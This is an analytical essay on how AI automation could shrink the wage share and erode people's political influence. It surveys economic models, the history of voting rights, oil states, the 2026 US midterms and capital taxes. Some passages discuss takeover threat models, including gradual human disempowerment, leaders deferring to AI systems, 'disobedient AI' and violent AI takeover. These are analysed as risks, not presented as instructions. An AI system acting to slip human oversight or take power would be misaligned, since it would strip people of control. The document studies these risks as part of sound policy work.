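Korinek and Suh state that the wage share tends to one in cases like the second. This looks like a slip, because with a fixed number of workers, the share has to fall if wages grow more slowly than output.

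Two of their simulations assume that task complexity has a maximum, and base their timing on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI would arrive within 5 to 20 years. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. If it takes 5 years, wages collapse after about 3 years. In another simulation, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse too, but start to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

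The worry about gradual disempowerment draws on the 20-year simulation. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, points out that it inspired the only chart in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Nottingham at first hoped that people could avoid this outcome by taking on ever more complex tasks, perhaps with AI's help, but came to doubt it because high wages are a reason to automate. Korinek and Suh's model leaves out this incentive, since its technology advances at the same pace regardless of wages.

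*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes another way for AI to catch up. If tasks are hard to substitute for each other, the economy devotes more effort to the ones AI does badly. This may help wages for a while, but people doing these tasks also produce data that AI can use to learn them, so wages eventually stagnate. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) reaches a less pessimistic conclusion. In its main example, what people earn near full automation depends partly on whether technology makes them more productive at the remaining tasks faster than those tasks disappear.

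Scarce natural resources worsen the outlook for wages. When Korinek and Suh assume that land and minerals receive 10% of income, capital eventually stops growing and automation outpaces it, even if some tasks are never automated. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarcer than capital after about 25. The wage share settles above zero because capital stops growing, but it can be tiny.

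### Work that people value because a person did it

Even if machines could play music perfectly, some people would still pay to hear a person perform. The economist Philip Trammell shows how such a taste could raise the wage share to almost 100% in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for a research organisation. Suppose that people consume *K* units of machine-made goods and *L* units of things that only people can provide. Their satisfaction is

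10 × (1 − exp(−*K*)) + (1 − exp(−*L*))

where exp(−*K*) starts at 1 and shrinks by 63% with each further unit of *K*. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 points of satisfaction and human work only 1. People could live well without any concerts.

In a competitive market, the price of a good is proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit adds, which is 10 × exp(−*K*) for machine-made goods and exp(−*L*) for human work. If *L* stays at 1, spending on human work stays at 0.37. Spending on machine-made goods, which is *K* × 10 × exp(−*K*), falls from 3.7 when *K* is 1 to 0.34 when *K* is 5 and 0.005 when *K* is 10. The wage share therefore rises from 9% to 52% and then to 99%. By then, people have so many machine-made goods that one more adds almost no satisfaction, while a concert adds as much as before.

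The result depends on there being a limit to the satisfaction machine-made goods can provide. If the first term were 10 × ln *K*, which has no limit, each doubling of *K* would halve the price, so spending on machine-made goods would stay at 10 and the wage share at 3.5%. If satisfaction grew with the square root of *K*, the wage share would tend to zero.

Trammell doubts that the ceiling will hold, because people keep inventing things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly everything on songs. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today, because other firms developed new sodas instead of producing huge amounts of one rival. With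 advanced AI, machines would also do the inventing.

Other scarce or contested goods could also absorb people's money. Natural beaches, historical artefacts and clear flight paths are limited in supply, just as concert pianists are. Countries in an arms race may always want more weapons, and some philanthropists may never run out of uses for money. Even rich people who care mainly about status may compete over how much capital they own instead of how many people they employ.

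Human work also takes up customers' time. Someone who spends an evening at a concert gives up other ways to spend it, and those alternatives will improve. Some passengers already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver, and might still prefer it even if the driver added nothing to the fare. If machine-made experiences become good enough, people may not want human ones at any price.

The best evidence in the Forethought essay comes from a 2023 study by Joachim Hubmer. In the United States, richer people spend a larger fraction of their money on labour-intensive goods, and capital goods have become cheaper relative to consumption goods. Both should have supported the wage share, yet it fell, because new technology kept creating uses for capital. But people in that period mostly bought human work for what it produced, so we can infer little from this evidence about how much they will pay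 specifically to have a human do the work. Trammell concedes that people spend more on watching humans play chess than on watching computers, although computers play better.

Such work would have to grow a lot from its current size. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%. Some teaching and nursing may also count, because pupils and patients may want a person. But if most of the money went to a few famous performers, a high wage share would do little for everyone else.

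### A smaller share of a larger output

Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that further automation should raise average wages even as it lowers the wage share. They estimate that the share is above its wage-maximising level in the United States, Japan and ten European countries. For the United States, they estimate that lowering the share by 1% of its level would raise wages by 2.4%, and that the falling share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

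As with the bakery's new ovens, workers gain if automation raises output per hour by a larger percentage than it lowers the share. In the simplest version of their formula, with an elasticity of substitution of one,

wage = *u* × *B* × *c*^(1 − *u*)

where *u* is the wage share, *B* is the level of technology and *c* is capital per hour of work. A lower *u* gives capital more weight in production, which raises output if *c* is large. The wage is highest when *u* equals 1 ÷ ln *c*. If *c* is 240 dollars, that is about 18%, and lowering the share from 60% to 59% raises the wage by nearly 4%.

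Autor and Kausik assume competitive markets, constant returns and a constant elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries. They caution that the result wouldn't hold if firms used market power to lower the wage share, because profits would rise without the gain in output that supports wages.

A more serious problem is that the estimate of 2.4% depends on the unit used to measure capital, and the choice of unit seems arbitrary. If capital is counted in thousands of dollars, *c* is 0.24 instead of 240, and the same one-point fall in the share lowers the wage by about 3%. The formula keeps *B* fixed when the share changes, and holding it fixed means something different in each unit.

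There is better support for the general idea that the wage share and the wage can move in opposite directions, as they have in the United States. In Korinek and Suh's formula, automation first raises wages and later lowers them. More AI capital lowers the share when the elasticity of substitution is above 1, but *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* finds that it lowers the wage only when the elasticity is above about 3. Between those values, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of total income.

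### Who would own the capital

If nearly all income goes to capital, living standards depend on who owns it. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, discuss Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality keeps growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because a family that kept buying ovens lowered the return on ovens and raised bakers' pay, which limited how far inequality could grow. If ovens no longer need bakers, returns stay high and nothing pushes wages up.

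Capital is much more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, by Trammell and Patel's estimate, well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and the poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own home. A modest house in Kansas City isn't used to produce chips or robots, so its owner would gain little from automation.

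Small differences in saving compound quickly when returns are high. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 20% a year. One reinvests everything and the other spends half. After 30 years, the first family is nearly 14 times as rich as the second. The second has no practical way to catch up, since it can't earn more by working harder or starting a business that AI could run better.

Unequal access to investments can also widen the wealth gap between families. Many AI firms are private, and only founders, early employees and large investors can buy into them while they grow fastest. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. If a large investor earns 22% a year and a small one earns 20%, each dollar the large investor put in will be worth 64% more after 30 years than each dollar the small one did, even if both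 reinvest everything. Trammell and Patel note that AI might reduce this advantage by making private firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

They expect the same division between countries. Poor countries have been catching up partly because foreign equipment and methods make their workers more productive. Once capital can produce without workers, a country's income will depend mostly on how much capital it starts with. Oil and minerals may help a few countries, but natural resources currently account for only about 5% of world income.

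Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital's share can rise without reaching 100%. It would reach 100% only if capital were a perfect substitute for labour or kept growing without limit relative to labour. People keep adding capital only if the return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting. AI equipment becomes obsolete so quickly that Albrecht considers depreciation of 30% a year plausible. If savers also want 3%, the return has to stay above 33% forever. If it doesn't, capital stops growing, and its share might settle at 70% or 80%.

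This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of a wage share of exactly zero, but a 33% return may be easier to reach than it sounds. In Korinek and Suh's model, the return on capital under full automation doesn't fall as capital grows, so once it exceeds 33%, it stays above it. They assume a return of 50% a year. Chips also lose value quickly partly because newer ones do more for the same money, so the amount of compute can keep growing even when the total value of chips does not.

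Albrecht also treats perfect substitution as making labour worthless. But in Restrepo's model, people and AI are perfect substitutes, and people still earn the value of the compute they save. The wage share falls only because compute grows while the number of people stays the same. If compute stopped growing once it reached a hundred times the human level, the wage share would stay above zero but could be no higher than about 1%.

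### Assumptions and results

No economy has come close to full automation, so these forecasts differ mainly because their assumptions do.

| Assumption | Wage | Wage share | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do all work and compute grows without limit (Restrepo) | Settles near the cost of the compute that would replace the worker | Tends to zero | At most 50% when AI compute matches human work, about 1% at a hundred times as much |
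| The same, but AI also does research | Keeps growing, more slowly than output | Tends to zero | Depends on growth of compute |
| Compute stops growing (Thompson and colleagues) | Depends on how much work is worth automating | Stays above zero | Transition could take decades |
| Human tasks have a maximum complexity (Korinek and Suh) | Rises, then collapses | Tends to zero | Collapse after about 3 years if full automation takes 5, and before year 20 if it takes 20 |
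| No maximum, slow automation | Grows as fast as output | Settles well above zero | No end point |
| No maximum, faster automation that capital can still keep up with | Grows more slowly than output | Tends to zero | Gradual |
| People get enough of machine-made goods but not of human work (Forethought's example) | Rises relative to the price of machine-made goods | Tends to 100% | Once machine-made goods are plentiful |
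| AI keeps inventing goods that people want more of (Forethought's forecast) | Could rise or fall | Tends to zero | Slower than without a taste for human work |
| Competitive markets and a share above its wage-maximising level (Autor and Kausik) | Rises with further automation | Falls | From today's levels, with no date for an end point |
| The return on capital eventually falls too low for further growth (Albrecht) | Stays positive | Settles above zero, perhaps at 20% to 30% | When the return no longer covers depreciation and waiting |

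## From economic leverage to political influence

If machines do nearly all the work, people will live on what they own and what governments pay them. Laws protect ownership and governments set the payments, so people's income would depend on their political influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this influence would shrink too, because much of it comes from people being needed.

### The argument

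They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People steer these systems explicitly, as by voting, and implicitly, because the systems need them.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some incentives already reward harm to people, and AI would follow them more effectively.
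5. Losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture make each other worse.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

Much depends on whether voting weakens when the economy stops needing people's work, since people can vote without having jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue, but with politicians relying on AI systems for advice and for drafting and interpreting laws. Citizens would find it hard to follow what the government does, and a government that could run without their cooperation would lose little by ignoring them.

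If a healthy state tried to repair a damaged economy by taxing AI firms and paying everyone an income, citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it, and the firms could spend part of their profits on lobbying against the tax. AI could also remove a limit on the spread of harmful ideas in a culture. Such ideas used to need living people to spread them, so a movement that told its followers to stop farming would have died out when they starved. AI systems could keep spreading the movement's ideas whatever happened to its followers.

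In relative disempowerment, people are rich but have little say. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and reach more people than ever, yet have little influence in the countries around them. A government might keep crime low and provide excellent services while its main decisions no longer depend on voters, or even politicians.

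Absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet basic needs, could follow without anyone intending it. Suppose a household has an annual income of 100,000 dollars that grows 2% a year, and pays 10,000 dollars a year in rent for the land it lives on. If demand from AI firms raises the rent 10% a year, it exceeds the household's whole income after about 30 years, even though that income has grown by more than 80%. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, described a similar sequence in an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He expects a long, comfortable period first, then a dangerous one when land or energy becomes scarce.

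Handing decisions to machines does not in itself amount to either condition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the rules. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence.

### Taxes on work

Rich countries get most of their revenue from people rather than companies. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD member's revenue in 2022, according to Drago and Laine (2025) in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on what happens to people when AI replaces their labour. Personal income taxes and social security contributions made up about half. The US federal government collected about $4.9 trillion in the 2024 fiscal year, including $2.4 trillion in individual income taxes and $1.7 trillion in payroll taxes. Some of the income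 tax came from dividends and capital gains, but if three quarters of it came from pay, taxes on work made up about 70% of federal revenue.

A falling wage share changes this even if tax rates stay the same. Suppose a government taxes pay at 30% and capital income at 15%:

| Wage share | Revenue as a share of output | Part of revenue that comes from pay |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | 75% |
| 40% | 21% | 57% |
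| 20% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 16% | 10% |

At a wage share of 20%, the government could get its revenue back to 24% of output by taxing capital at 22.5%. It would then depend on the owners of capital for three quarters of its budget.

Sales taxes, which supply a little under a third of revenue in the OECD, would not restore the old relationship. If a government pays someone 20,000 dollars a year and collects 4,000 in sales tax when they spend it, that person still costs the government 16,000.

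It is less clear how much influence people get from paying taxes. They can't easily refuse, because employers deduct most income tax before workers see the money. The stronger connection is that a government collects more tax from a productive population, which gives it a reason to pay for schools, roads and courts. Drago and Laine use this to answer the objection that parents will always want human teachers. They argue that even if parents do, the state will have lost its financial reason to fund the schools. The state could still have a political reason to fund them. Governments spend heavily on care for the very old, who will never repay it in taxes.

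### Strikes, soldiers and officials

Strikes have won political rights as well as pay. In 1893 a general strike in Belgium secured the vote for all adult men, though wealthier and better-educated men got extra votes. Such a strike depends on stopping output, so automation weakens it in the same way it weakens a strike over pay.

A government also needs people to enforce its orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limits rulers in two ways. Rulers can't do too much harm to their soldiers' families, and soldiers can refuse to act. In August 1991, for example, elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Autonomous weapons would remove both limits, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew.

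The need for mass armies has fallen without a loss of voting rights. The United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945, nearly 9% of its population, and now has about 1.3 million on active duty, or 0.4%. The draft ended in 1973, yet voting rights expanded in those decades, with the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and a lower voting age in 1971. So a democracy can lose one kind of dependence on its citizens and remain a democracy. But the government still needed them as workers and taxpayers, and the smaller military is still made up of people who can refuse an unlawful order, so this precedent would not cover an army of machines.

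Civil servants are a similar check because a ruler needs thousands of them to apply a law, and some will object or delay. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments may prefer AI systems partly for this reason, since the systems don't build their own power bases if their operators can control them.

### Consumers' spending

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, so firms have to care what people want. Consumers' influence over firms depends on their income, whatever its source. A boycott costs a firm the same sales whether its customers live on wages, dividends or public payments.

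Consumption could still shrink relative to the economy. If output grows tenfold while people consume three times as much, consumption falls from 70% of output to 21%. The rest would go mostly to investment, such as data centres, power plants and robots. Drago and Laine think that much of the economy could eventually consist of firms and states selling each other land, energy and computing, with ordinary consumers playing little part.

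Production in a heavily automated economy would still serve someone's purposes, possibly those of a few rich owners or a government at war. Spending power therefore protects most people only if they receive some of the capital income.

### Why elites extended the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that elites gave poorer people the vote to prevent revolution. A promise to share more wealth would not have been enough, because elites could break it once the danger had passed.

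Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which the elite gets 70 and everyone else 30. A successful revolt would cut output to 60 a year, all of it going to the majority. But the majority can organise a revolt only in a crisis, about one year in ten, and the elite has no reason to pay in the other nine. Even if the elite handed over everything in each crisis year, the majority would average only 37 a year, so it would do better to revolt. The vote lets the majority tax the elite every year. With taxes of 30, the majority gets its 60 without a revolt, and the elite keeps 40, whereas a revolt would leave it with nothing.

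If the majority could threaten revolt every year, the elite could buy it off every year without sharing the vote. In this theory, people win lasting rights because they know their strength is temporary.

Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which enlarged the electorate from about 500,000 to 800,000, followed serious riots in Bristol and Nottingham. Using European data from 1820 to 1938, Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in 2014 that countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary unrest elsewhere in Europe. But other motives may have mattered too. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that many in Britain's elite wanted a wider vote because it would make politicians compete by offering public services, such as clean water, instead of favours for a few. Duvenaud stresses competition between countries, arguing that countries that educated their citizens and gave them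 power built better armies and economies.

These explanations have different implications for AI. If elites extended the vote because they feared revolt, automated policing removes that reason. If they extended it because of international competition, automated work and armies remove that reason too. If they wanted better public services for themselves, the vote never depended on poor people's leverage.

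The history of how people won the vote also doesn't show whether they can keep it. Acemoglu and Robinson's later work includes coups, from which the elite gains if it saves more in taxes than it loses by ending democracy. In the example, suppose automation cuts the majority's earnings from 30 to 5 and voters raise taxes to keep their income at 60. The elite now pays 55 instead of 30, so it has nearly twice as much to gain from a coup. But if output also grows tenfold, 55 is less than 6% of the elite's income, and a coup may not be worth the risk. Fast growth could therefore protect democracy, as long as voters don't demand a constant share of output.

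### What oil states show

Oil-funded rentier states are the closest existing comparison to a state funded by AI. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* describes a large body of research that links oil to autocracy, weak institutions and civil conflict. The landmark study, Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. This seemed to be partly because oil let governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

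Comparing countries can mislead, because countries with oil may have been autocratic for other reasons. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become more autocratic as their resource income grew. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to hurt democracy only around the 1970s, when governments took over an industry whose profits had largely gone to foreign companies.

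The political effects of automation may depend on who collects the income from AI. Private companies own most advanced AI, so a government would receive the profits only through taxes, and the companies might gain more political power than the state. A government that took over its AI industry would be more like an oil state, because it would collect the income directly.

Drago and Laine think AI income will have a stronger effect than oil income. Oil states still need people to fight and run the government, and they have to prepare for the oil to run out. AI could do the fighting and administration, and it would keep improving.

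But their own examples show that oil states can turn out very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births between 1971 and 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it claims that most citizens of Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty.

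Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. In their account, autocrats built welfare states when they felt threatened and kept the money when they felt safe. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, and it suggests that rulers would share less if AI protected them from revolt. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who shares wealth out of fear can stop when the fear passes.

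Norway is a more hopeful case. It gets about 30% of its public revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per citizen, but it was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Most leading AI companies are in the United States, an established democracy, so Norway may be a more relevant case than Oman, although Norway still needs its people to work.

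### People who have influence without working

Votes can evidently substitute for economic leverage, and pensioners are the most familiar example. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich countries carefully protect their incomes. In the 2024 US election, about three quarters of citizens aged 65 or over voted, compared with about half of those under 25.

The researcher Tom Davidson criticises the argument in his essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. In the comments, a co-author of the original paper replied that old people's influence mostly wanes well before they die, as they lose their jobs and connections. This reply is weak if we judge influence by public spending. A better reply is that pensioners live among workers who pay for their pensions and expect to draw pensions themselves. If nobody worked, the owners of AI would be paying for a group they had no prospect of joining.

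The same reasoning applies to voting rights in general. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for businesses run by AI systems, answers the worry about disempowerment by noting that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Duvenaud doubts this power will matter much. He expects every politician to promise to protect jobs without having a workable way to do it, because a country that slowed automation would fall behind its rivals. Governments also keep some decisions away from voters, as when they built nuclear weapons without a referendum.

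Duvenaud also expects people without jobs to have more time for protest, and governments to restrict protest in response. Wiblin saw a tension in the idea that people would lose political power because they had become such effective activists, and Duvenaud agreed that this was what he meant. But an elected government that wanted to silence most of its voters would first have to avoid being voted out, so his scenario requires something like a coup, or a majority that turns against a minority.

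#### Owners of capital

Davidson's main objection is that income would continue even if wages disappeared. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between easily copied systems would push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

The paper's co-authors reply that owners depend on the state to enforce their property rights. Davidson asks why this would matter more than it does today. They answer that someone who loses their savings now can go back to work, but a person who could not work might starve. Duvenaud adds that ownership has failed to preserve power before. England's aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections when industrialisation began, but most of the new wealth went to other people.

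The co-authors also compare future humans to British monarchs, who can't spend the taxes that officials still collect in their name. A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power gradually, since Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and James II was deposed. The commenter's examples look more like a violent takeover by AI than a gradual loss of human power.

#### Rulers who control AI

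Davidson also finds it hard to see how the people who run powerful states and AI companies could lose control, provided that AI systems do what their operators want. There may be only a few dozen such people, and they would have honest AI advisers to warn them and strong reasons to coordinate. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite obedient AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI.

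In reply, a co-author argued that people at the top often serve their institution more than they direct it. A government's AI systems would probably serve the government as an organisation, and its leaders might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. Another reply was that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that kept them rich and powerful for a century and then left everything to their AI.

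Davidson has the stronger argument, because the replies do not explain why leaders with obedient and honest AI would fail to change its instructions. But he concedes that states lose their incentive to put citizens first when citizens' labour has no economic value, and that power could end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. For most people, who would be outside that group, it may make little difference whether a few people or nobody is in charge.

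### The US midterms of November 2026

The American elections of November 2026 show how voters respond to AI while most of them still have jobs. Democrats won control of Congress with at least 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. In *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding the industry to account. It found only two Democratic advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned these companies.

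The clearest evidence comes from local votes on data centres, because residents vote on the issue directly. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that the side that wanted to limit construction won 40 of 41 votes. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition, including five complete bans, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. Places with organised opposition are more likely to hold such votes, but a Gallup survey in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

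*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans supported by the AI industry's campaign groups lost despite the industry's money. One of them, the South Carolina senator Darline Graham, had received 4.5 million dollars in AI money.

But the Democratic victory should not be credited to AI. Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that only 1% of voters said AI drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In a headline reposted by the privacy group EPIC, the share who cited AI was 56%. Both figures could be right if one poll asked for the main reason and the other for any reason. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose had records in favour of AI. But Republicans were generally much friendlier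 to data centres than Democrats, so almost any group of defeated Republicans would have had similar records.

Politicians did respond to the mood. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, both became more sceptical of data centres before election day. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, agrees that AI decided few votes outside local contests but thinks the election result makes strong AI laws much more likely. Such laws would still need President Trump's signature, since Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities to override a veto. *As the US Midterms Approach* reports that the president had already issued an order on AI that went against what voters in both Republican and Democratic states wanted.

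The wage share has fallen by about eleven points since 2000, yet voters can still replace their governments and stop construction in their towns. So political influence doesn't shrink in step with the wage share, at least at the wage share's current level. This is weak evidence about a fully automated economy, because Kulveit and colleagues would also expect voters to have influence while the economy still depends on their work.

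The elections are better evidence about whether people will let automation continue. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. After the vote, Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data centre capacity. But if the projects move to other states or countries, Duvenaud's argument about competition will look stronger.

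### Why timing matters

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, people with temporary strength should use it to gain something lasting. The Reform Act, for example, outlasted the riots of 1831. If AI is going to erode workers' leverage, voters and unions are in a similar position today, able to get laws and ownership rights that they might be unable to win later. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues on these grounds that governments should tax AI before they lose their reasons to look after citizens.

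Davidson takes the opposite view on urgency, arguing that a gradual problem becomes easier to see as it grows, so people will later understand it better and have more capable AI to help them solve it. They will know more by then, but their leverage may have shrunk.

How long they can wait depends on the speed of automation. If the US wage share kept falling at its pace since early 2024, 6.6 points a decade, it would take 50 years to go from 53% to 20%, and Americans would elect a new Congress 25 times in that period. In the example based on Restrepo's model, the upper limit on the share drops from 50% to 1% in 11 years, which leaves time for five or six congressional elections.

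People who secure rights early can still lose them, because a later government can repeal a law or seize property. Rights last longer if many people benefit from them and if taking them away requires the cooperation of judges, officials and police who might refuse. Automating those jobs would therefore weaken even rights secured early.

### How to tell whether influence is falling

A lower wage share and weaker political influence could appear together even if the first did not cause the second. A government that stops listening to workers may weaken unions and so lower the wage share. Drago and Laine note that freedom declined worldwide for the nineteenth year in a row in 2024, while the wage share had been falling in most large economies. But the wage share also fell in Scandinavia, where democracy stayed strong. The most informative cases would be countries where automation clearly lowered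 the wage share before any decline in political influence.

Researchers can measure political influence by checking whose wishes become law. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed changes in US policy with opinion surveys. They found that average citizens' views had almost no effect after controlling for the views of affluent people and organised interests. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most proposals, so few cases show whose views prevail. Automation could provide more of these cases, because people who live on wages and people who live on profits should disagree about it more often.

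Some indicators are easy to misread. Drago and Laine suggest watching for the moment when rich countries' revenue starts to look like an oil state's, but Norway's already does and its voters are in charge. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how complex laws become, though laws were hard to read long before AI. What governments do with their revenue, and whether people can still reverse a decision, would tell us more:

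| Where to look | Influence falls with the wage share | Influence holds as the wage share falls |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending | Spending on schools, health and pensions shrinks relative to output as taxes on pay dwindle | It keeps pace with output, even though the money now comes from capital |
| Disputes over AI | Owners increasingly win when most voters disagree with them | Most voters win at least as often as before |
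| Election promises | Winners promise to limit automation, and the limits never take effect | Limits become law and companies obey them |
| Protests and strikes | Governments restrict them as they become cheaper to ignore | They stay legal and still win concessions |
| Police and armed forces | Machines carry out orders that nobody is in a position to refuse | Human officers keep the authority to refuse |
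| Decisions made by AI | Legislatures and courts stop overturning them, or no longer can | They overturn some, and the systems comply |

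## Policies that could keep people's income and influence

In a fully automated economy, a government could pay every household a generous income and then stop a year later. Replacing lost wages is therefore a separate aim from preserving people's influence, which requires power that others can't easily take away.

### What it would take to replace lost wages

Suppose that most households, meaning everyone outside a rich minority, receive all wages and own 30% of capital. The government taxes capital income at 10% and pays the proceeds to these households. Their part of all income is then

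*u* + (1 − *u*) × [*s*(1 − *t*) + *t*]

where *u* is the wage share, *s* is the fraction of capital they own and *t* is the tax rate.

At today's wage share of 53%, these households receive about 70% of all income. If the wage share fell to 10%, they would receive about 43%. Raising their share back to 70% would require a tax of about 53% (the match with today's wage share is a coincidence). Alternatively, the tax could stay at 10% if these households owned 63% of capital.

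| Percent of all income | Wages | Own capital, after tax | Transfers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage share 53% | 53.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 70.4 |
| Wage share 10% | 10.0 | 24.3 | 9.0 | 43.3 |
| Wage share 10%, tax raised to 53% | 10.0 | 12.7 | 47.7 | 70.4 |
| Wage share 10%, ownership raised to 63% | 10.0 | 51.4 | 9.0 | 70.4 |

Households receive the same income in the last two rows, but about two thirds of it comes from the government with the higher tax, compared with about an eighth with broader ownership.

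The example is simplified. It treats everything except wages as capital income, although some of that money pays to replace worn-out machines or goes to sales taxes. It assumes that wages are untaxed and that no tax revenue is spent on schools, courts or defence. Its least realistic assumption is probably that a higher tax doesn't change how much people invest. The example also covers only shares of output, not amounts. If automation raised output by more than 63%, households with 43% of the new total would have more to spend than before.

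### Taxes on capital and compute

Trammell and Patel think a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide, will be essentially the only way to stop inequality from growing without limit once capital can replace labour. Such a tax would be easier in some ways than it is today. Governments now avoid high taxes partly because they discourage people from working hard or starting businesses, and that reason disappears if machines do both. Voters may also object less to taxing inherited wealth, since they tend to see it as less deserved than pay.

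The choice of tax affects people's influence as well as their income. A flat tax on consumption, paid back in equal amounts to everyone, would raise money without discouraging saving. But it would still let ownership become concentrated among a few people, so Trammell and Patel prefer to tax capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They would tax large inheritances most and subsidise small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. Roughly half of what people leave behind is money they had saved in case they lived longer, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive.

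One serious drawback of taxing capital income to fund transfers is slower growth. Suppose that capital earns 20% a year, output is proportional to capital, owners reinvest everything they keep and households spend their transfers. The economy then grows 18% a year with a 10% tax and 9.4% with a 53% tax. After seven years, households would have more income with 43% of the faster economy's income than with 70% of the slower one's. This is an extreme case, and the higher tax wouldn't slow growth if households saved their transfers. The lower tax would also leave households with less influence, since the rich minority would own most of a much larger economy.

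The harder problem is that capital can leave. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor then reinvests all returns in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. At 20% it takes a little over two years, and at 100% about seven months. Robot factories that need no local workers could be built almost anywhere, including in international waters.

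Trammell and Patel suggest that countries coordinate, perhaps using AI to make cheating easier to detect and threats of punishment more credible. They call this a tenuous hope, and the record so far supports their caution. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of only 15%, and in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from much of it.

An agreement would be easier to enforce early. Tax havens today have small economies because they have few people, so large countries can punish them at little cost to themselves. A haven that attracted most of the world's robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

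Land and minerals can't move, but they earn only about 5% of income. Even if the government taxed away all of that income and gave it to the households in the example, they would recover only about 3 of the 27 points they had lost.

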